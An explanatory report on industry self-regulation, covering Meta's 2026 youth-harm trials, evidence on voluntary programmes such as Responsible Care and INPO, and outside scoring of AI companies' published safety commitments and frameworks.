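According to a complaint by Massachusetts, Zuckerberg in 2020 overruled staff who wanted to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. The school districts' filing alleges that Meta researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default in 2019, and that the company held back after estimating that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year. Both accounts come from Meta's opponents in court. If they are accurate, the 2019 decision is close to a textbook externality, because Meta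 would have borne the loss of users, while the harm from strangers' messages fell on other people's children. Requiring data on harm before banning the filters resembles the lead industry's demand for proof.

Documents like these are good evidence that a company knew of a danger, and sometimes that it chose to accept it. They don't show how often the company heeded warnings, because plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to show a jury the memos that led it to fix a problem quickly. The files can also be incomplete in ways that favour the company. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years, Google had automatically deleted employees' chat messages after a day unless someone chose to keep them.

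### The trials of 2026

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta within two days of each other in March 2026, on quite different questions.

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. But the verdict concerns one person, and a "substantial factor" need not be the main cause.

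New Mexico sued Meta under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks to children, including sexual exploitation, but not whether Instagram had made anyone ill. To count the violations, the jury estimated how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms but would have stayed away if properly informed of the risks. It settled on 75,000 and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

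In a second stage without a jury, a judge then considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory and argued that a court may order such a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison but treated the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. In August, the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing cause of the state's youth mental health crisis and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. The judge also found that the platforms provide a valuable service, that rivals share the blame, and that criminals use Snapchat more than any other platform to blackmail children with sexual images.

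The table gives the main outcomes against Meta from March to early November 2026.

| Case | What the court decided | Result | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube were negligent and harmed her | $6 million | Judge refused a new trial in June; both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico, child safety | Meta misled people about risks to children | $375 million | Second stage held in May |
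| New Mexico, public nuisance | Meta contributed substantially to a public harm | $567 million and changes to the platforms | Meta said it would appeal |
| Nearly all US states, Oakland | Nothing; Meta settled during the trial | Up to $18 billion and changes to the platforms | Federal judge approved the main settlement |
| New Mexico, privacy | Meta wilfully deceived Facebook users | $25 billion | Meta indicated that it would appeal |
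| Two teenagers, Los Angeles | Nothing; Meta settled as the trial began | Private settlements | Snap settled a few days later |

Few of the thousands of remaining cases have produced a ruling on the facts. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers due for trial after Kaley either settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Snap settled with the last two teenagers in November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the companies, says the next school district's trial, for Tucson in Arizona, is due in January 2027, and accuses the companies of avoiding the test cases. Firms also settle weak claims to avoid costs and bad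 publicity, so the settlements prove little about causation either way, but they do keep more documents and testimony from being tested in front of a jury.

On appeal, the companies will probably rely on legal arguments as much as on the facts. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs tried to avoid it by suing over design features such as autoplay. If a higher court accepts the Section 230 defence anyway, the companies could escape liability without a court finding that their products are safe. YouTube also argues that it is a video service, not social media.

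### How large is the harm?

The companies' best factual defence is that researchers disagree about whether social media causes much mental illness. In New Mexico, three of Meta's expert witnesses said that studies do not definitively establish that it does. The judge considered their approach too restrictive and preferred the testimony of Zachary Ward, a health scientist who testified for the state. Ward used published studies and a 2023 survey of the state's pupils to estimate that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. His estimate for disordered eating among middle school pupils was 40%.

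Estimates like these depend heavily on separating cause from correlation. The survey found that high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than others to have symptoms of depression. Part of that gap could exist because unhappy teenagers spend longer on their phones. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first.

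Most published estimates of the average effect are small. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differ from one another.

- Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.
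- Jean Twenge and colleagues (2022) reanalysed some of the same data, looking at social media and girls in particular, and found much stronger associations, from 0.11 to 0.24. Twenge later testified for New Mexico.
- Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) used Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges from 2004. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job.
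- Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations without Facebook and 0.04 without Instagram.

In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found too little evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

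A small average effect can harm many people. Suppose 10% of teenagers would be depressed without social media, distress follows a bell curve, and social media raises everyone's distress by 0.06 standard deviations. The depressed share would rise to about 11.1%. Among 20 million teenagers, that is roughly 220,000 more cases, and about a tenth of all cases would be due to social media.

That is well below Ward's 26%. On the same assumptions, Ward's estimate would require an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations if 10% of teenagers have symptoms, or 0.24 if 30% do, which is about three to four times the Facebook result. Some of the difference may be real, because the experiment studied adults who gave up one app for a few weeks and could switch to another, whereas teenagers may use several for years, and their friends use them too. But reverse causation in the survey estimate could also explain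 some of the difference. The evidence seems strong enough to justify precautions but not to support a precise count of victims.

The dispute matters less for sexual exploitation, because when an adult blackmails a child over Instagram, the harm is clear without a correlation. A New Mexico investigator testified that the state receives dozens of reports of such cases a month. Meta measured part of that risk in internal tests in 2019. According to an estimate given in court, about 70,800 children in the state suffered sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. That figure covers much more than Meta's products, so Instagram's share is still uncertain.

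### Safeguards, and when they arrived

Meta says it has worked for years to protect teenagers, and it introduced safeguards before any jury ruled against it. In 2021 it made new Instagram accounts private by default for users under 16. In 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which limit who can message young users and silence notifications at night. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later testified for New Mexico, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools in 2025 with academics and campaign groups. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed and that only eight worked without problems. Meta called their report misleading.

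The settlement with the states goes further, giving users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, both of which only a parent can lift. The terms ban visible like counts for these users, along with the cosmetic surgery filters that staff had wanted to remove in 2020. An independent auditor will be able to take concerns to the states' attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta agreed to the terms eight days after the trial opened, and little in them required new technology.

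These payments give Meta a weaker incentive than the headline figures suggest. Meta owes the states in the main settlement $12.19 billion over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). That is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Florida's attorney general, who did not join the settlement, called it "peanuts", Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reports. The two earlier New Mexico awards totaled $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, and investors seemed unconcerned by them, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The $25 billion privacy penalty, if it survives, would be far larger, at about five months' profit.

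If other platforms accept similar terms, the settlement's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour, the night-time block grows to nine hours, and Meta's payment rises to $17.1 billion. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join, saying that the protections would be fully effective only if they did. The argument has some force, because a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. It also fits the economic models in which firms accept costly precautions only when their rivals do too. It does less to explain why Instagram kept recommending children's accounts to suspected groomers, since Meta didn't need its rivals' agreement to stop that.

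## Statistical studies of industry self-regulation

Researchers test whether an industry's own rules make its members behave better on average by comparing firms that joined a self-regulation programme with similar firms that did not. Lawsuits and inquiries can show that a particular company ignored a warning, but they cannot show this average effect. The most thorough comparisons are of the US chemical industry, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not they belong to a programme.

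### Who joins

Firms choose whether to join a self-regulation programme, so members differ from non-members before it has any effect. In a hypothetical industry of 100 factories, each emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year. Forty have already ordered equipment that will cut their emissions by 20%, and the other 60 have no such plans. An industry association then launches a programme that has no effect. Thirty of the 40 factories with new equipment join because they will have good news to report, and 10 of the others also join. A year later, members' emissions have fallen by an average of 15% and non-members' by about 3%. Comparing the two groups would make the programme appear to have cut emissions by almost 12 percentage points.

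RFF's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* calls self-selection a major difficulty in evaluating any voluntary programme, since firms that can easily cut emissions are more likely to join. The bias can also run the other way. If the dirtiest factories join because they most need the publicity, a programme that slightly reduces their pollution may appear to have increased it.

### Responsible Care and pollution

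In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

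The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but never had.

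King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of the firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They compared the total with what a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how the gap changed from year to year.

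Members polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in pace was modest, about a tenth of the typical variation in firms' yearly progress. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members.

That comparison doesn't account for unobserved differences between the two groups, so King and Lenox also tested whether a firm's progress changed when it joined or left. They found no significant effect in either direction. They were therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. They also suggested an innocent explanation for the slower progress: members may have reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

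The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the drop mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at members' emissions before and after 1989 would have concluded that Responsible Care was working well.

Few firms joined or left after 1990, so King and Lenox's second test relied on little data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001 using instrumental variables, which are influences that make a firm more likely to join but don't directly affect the pollution being measured. For example, if regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has already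 done part of what the programme requires. If Dow then joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Any later change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is better evidence of the programme's effect.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. One possible reason is that membership reduced the pressure on firms, so they used it as a substitute for cleaning up.

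The exact figure is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't copy a cleaner process from its New Jersey plants to its Louisiana plants. But copying would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain the increase in pollution. None of the studies found that Responsible Care reduced pollution, though they disagree about whether the programme increased it.

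Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, seemed to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up Responsible Care. Members got much of what they wanted from the programme without cutting pollution faster than other companies.

### A better result for accidents

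The most favourable evidence for Responsible Care concerns accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

This result depends heavily on the correction for which plants joined. In the slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, member plants had more accidents than others, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The model estimates that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-members' rate. For accidents linked to the programme's codes or to chemical processes, the estimate is 6.70, although these are a subset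 of all accidents and so can't be more common. The two estimates come from separate calculations, so this inconsistency doesn't prove that the programme had no effect, but it does suggest that the estimates are very imprecise. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

If the effect is real, it plausibly appeared for accidents and not for pollution because preventing accidents is easier and benefits the firm more. An explosion destroys the firm's own property and raises its insurance costs, and managers can often reduce the danger by paying more attention. Chief executives had to sign a yearly safety report, and executives from leading firms pressed laggards at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Self-regulation may therefore be better at reminding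 firms to protect themselves than at persuading them to protect other people.

### What outside certification added

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council, whose members had been grading themselves, announced that independent auditors would certify every member, and the new system started in 2005. The industry replied to King and Lenox in the Duke Chronicle that "a modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited this research with a direct role in improving the programme.

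Later studies found no sign that certification changed members' emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. From the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory, they subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession. The remaining difference was not distinguishable from zero. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

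These results are weak evidence against inspection in general, because the auditors were checking procedures. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a certificate meant that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not that its emissions were low. A company can pass an audit of its procedures while causing serious harm. Shortly before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, Facebook's outside assessor reported that the company's privacy controls were working. Certification under Responsible Care also had less left to improve, because government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

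### Other voluntary environmental programmes

Coglianese and Borck (2009), in *Voluntary Environmental Programs*, reviewed research on programmes run by industry, governments and campaign groups. In their framework, a programme's effect is roughly the number of participants multiplied by the average improvement it causes in each.

*Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), which concentrates on programmes run by governments, finds that few firms tend to join voluntary environmental programmes and that those that do tend to improve only a little. The EPA offered publicity and lighter inspection to firms that promised to go beyond the law. Its main programme, Performance Track, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have joined. Some members broke more rules than the average for their industry. Programmes with demanding entry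 requirements attract few firms, while those that are easy to join may require little that firms weren't already doing.

In the 1990s, the EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The agency announced that releases had fallen by half. One early study attributed a 28% reduction over the first three years to the programme, but a later one found that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme started. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when researchers excluded from the analysis two ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol already required firms to phase out.

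Even the part of the improvement that may be real happened under legal pressure. The EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals, and releases fell further in states with strong environmental groups. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when regulation is a real threat and the government checks members' claims. A US Energy Department register of greenhouse gas cuts had no such checks, and some participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The effectiveness of voluntary environmental programs*, summarise studies of seven programmes on three continents and likewise conclude that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

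ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, has somewhat better evidence behind it. Outside auditors certify that a site follows the standard, and one of the most careful studies found that certified sites spent about a week less in breach of the law.

### Food and alcohol pledges

In 2010, 16 large food companies pledged to sell 1.5 trillion fewer calories a year in the United States by 2015. By 2012 they had cut their sales by 6.4 trillion, more than four times the target, according to an evaluation led by the nutrition researcher Shu Wen Ng. But the pledge may have had no effect. Ng and Barry Popkin found that families with children had been buying fewer calories for years before the pledge, and that afterward their purchases from these companies fell by less than expected from the earlier trend.

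Pledges about advertising have done worse. Major US food companies began promising in 2006 to advertise healthier products to children. Dale Kunkel and colleagues (2015) found that about 80% of the foods in television advertising aimed at children in 2013 were in the poorest nutritional category, much the same as in 2007. Jonathan Noel and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies of the alcohol industry's marketing codes and concluded that the codes were failing to protect young people.

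England's effort to reduce salt in food is a useful comparison because companies took part voluntarily throughout. From 2003 to 2010, a government agency set salt targets for each type of food and monitored progress. In 2011, a new government replaced this with a looser system in which companies chose their own pledges. Men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year under the old system and 0.11 grams a year under the new one, according to Anthony Laverty and colleagues (2019). The decline also slowed for women. Companies may have made the easiest cuts first, which could explain some of the slowdown, but the timing suggests that outside targets and monitoring mattered.

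### When a promise is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They asked which sites complied better with the law after promising to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

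The finding about threats can be reconciled with the seemingly contradictory evidence from the 33/50 programme if inspections and threats affect firms differently. A firm that signs up to escape a particular penalty gets what it wanted as soon as it signs, whereas a firm that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep up its efforts. The threat of a future law can also persuade a whole industry to act without targeting any one firm.

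The finding about poor records is the more troubling for dangerous technologies, because it means self-regulation has the least effect on the firms that need it most. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The strongest example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979, about half the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted because a valve stuck and operators misread the situation. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake without serious consequences. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island. The accident released little radiation, but it nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and turned many Americans against nuclear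 power. The utilities founded INPO that December, and every company running a commercial reactor joined.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant for two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and experienced operators on loan from other companies. They watch people at work, compare what they see with standards stricter than the legal minimum, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it presents them to the industry's chief executives at a closed yearly meeting, where those with bad ratings have to face their peers. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its members graded themselves.

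The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Steven Shavell's model favours this kind of insurance, in which the insurer can see how careful the firm is. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, gives each utility a further financial interest in how the others run their plants. If an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

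The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO. It licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a member, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees considered INPO highly successful and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

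Peer pressure through INPO worked on most utilities, but INPO needed the regulator, the NRC, to change the worst one, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives soon left.

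Nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. James Ellis, then its head, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. He also said workers' total radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. According to the US Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and 91% in 2010. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, because reactors that rarely break down usually spend more time running.

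It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no non-members to compare with the members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and some of the worst plants closed. From the late 1990s many states deregulated electricity and a few companies bought up reactors. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked these changes to a 10% increase in operating performance. Most of the drop in automatic shutdowns came in the 1980s, before deregulation, but the NRC's new rules might explain it.

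The most important outcome, a meltdown, is also too rare to measure. No US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Even if the risk were as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of none in that time. At that rate, today's fleet of more than 90 reactors would have a meltdown about every 16 years. The clean record is encouraging, but it can't by itself prove that the plants are safe enough.

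INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in time.

### The conditions for success, and whether AI developers meet them

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who understand the industry but don't belong to it. In his later article for the Tuck School of Business, King adds that effective programmes usually have impartial checks and a forum where members can revise the rules. INPO's inspectors know the industry well but are hardly outsiders, so the NRC supplied the outside sanctions. The table compares the main conditions across three industries.

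| Condition | Chemical firms under Responsible Care, before 2002 | Nuclear operators under INPO | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required; members graded themselves | Regular visits by INPO and the NRC | Partly met; outside testing exists, mostly on terms the developer accepts |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Bad ratings, dearer insurance, referral to the NRC | Not met for joint promises |
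| Credible threat of law | Partly met | Met; the NRC can close a plant | Partly met; stronger in Europe than in the United States |
| Shared exposure to one accident | Reputation only | Reputation and a share of the damages | Weak |

Several AI developers let outside organisations test their models before release, which is more than Responsible Care asked of its members in the 1990s. But INPO goes further by regularly sending a team to every plant to watch how people work. A tester who sees only a finished model learns little about the company's security or its internal use of AI. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could in principle fill this gap. To resemble INPO, it would need to include the companies with the worst practices as well as the three that proposed it.

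The clearest gap is the lack of sanctions. Breaking the White House pledge of September 2026 or the Dumfries House Principles carries no announced penalty. FINRA can bar a broker from the business, and INPO can make a member's insurance more expensive, but no AI industry body has comparable power over a developer.

The threat of law is harder to judge. The EU and South Korea already have AI laws, but the US improvised its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and later lifted them. The NRC's power helped INPO because utilities knew roughly what would lead the regulator to act and could avoid that by running their plants well. A government that acts unpredictably may frighten AI companies without giving them much reason to follow their industry's standards.

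AI developers bear only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. A catastrophe caused by one of them would probably bring strict rules for all, as Three Mile Island did for reactors. After a smaller accident, though, customers can move to a competitor, and no AI company has to help pay for another's damage. Lawmakers could require AI companies to share these costs, as the Price-Anderson Act requires of reactor operators, but companies with a good safety record might object to insuring the rest.

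Even if developers met all four conditions, they would still compete far more than the utilities did. In INPO's early years most utilities were local monopolies, so a company lost no business by teaching a neighbour to run a reactor more safely. State regulators also generally let utilities recover the cost of safety work from their customers. An AI developer that shares its best safety methods may be helping a rival that wants the same customers.

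## Audits of AI companies' safety promises

Outsiders mostly have to judge AI companies' safety promises from what the companies publish, because no inspectors visit them the way INPO's teams visit nuclear plants. Researchers and campaigners have used this material to score the companies, and a watchdog has investigated releases that seemed to break a promise. None of this is an audit in the accounting sense, because the scorers had no right to see a company's internal records.

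### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. (The White House pledge of September 2026 is a separate one.) The companies promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming
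- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

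The White House set up no way of checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first comprehensive attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text, and applied them to all 16 companies, which produced 480 questions. Two researchers answered every question separately, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They accepted as evidence only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

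One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. To get the point, a company had to publicly name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection got the point because their documents describe safety assessments before launch and teams that can use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, did not. Many probably have such teams, but they hadn't published enough to prove it.

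The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the wording of the commitments left a lot to judgement. All four authors settled the disagreements by discussion.

On average, the companies satisfied about half of the indicators. The full text of Wang and colleagues' paper gives 53.3%, while the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 52%. OpenAI satisfied the most indicators, 25 of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple satisfied the fewest, with four (13.3%).

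The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. This commitment has three indicators, which cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and limits on which employees can reach them. Eleven companies scored zero, and none satisfied all three. (One passage puts the average at 22.9%, but if 11 of 16 companies have no points and nobody has full marks, it can't exceed 20.8%.)

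A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some of the 11 companies barely develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Still, each of the three indicators was satisfied by at least one company, which suggests the others could have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

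Scores can also be too generous. The average score for identifying AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, largely because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test.

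The companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The two-month difference probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had been committed for at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The same kind of self-selection makes Responsible Care hard to evaluate. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores can't be used to establish that signing changed what any of them did.

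### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The Seoul text goes further than the White House commitments because signatories say they will not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. By December 2025 it had found 12 published frameworks, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares their contents.

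| What the framework contains | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Three of the 12 frameworks, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds, although these were central to the companies' promises. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework of their own in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

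Every framework allows updates, so a scorer who checks only whether a company follows its current version would not notice if the company had weakened a promise.

### Grades from campaigners and academics

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) attempts a broader judgement of nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

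| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
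| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

OpenAI gets a C+ in one passage, but its score is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The finding most relevant to self-regulation is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the companies with conditions for halting development. The two findings are compatible, because a company can keep a condition in its framework but add an exception that makes it ineffective. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable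 safeguards. When OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025, it said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and still keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. But if every developer reserves the right to loosen its requirements in response to a less careful rival, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

The reviewers also criticised how the frameworks work in practice. Few thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. Almost no company lets a genuinely independent party review its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

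Five companies had made progress by publishing fuller frameworks, partly because laws in Europe and the United States were about to require them. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after describing its threat scenarios in more detail, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and the risks of models used inside the company.

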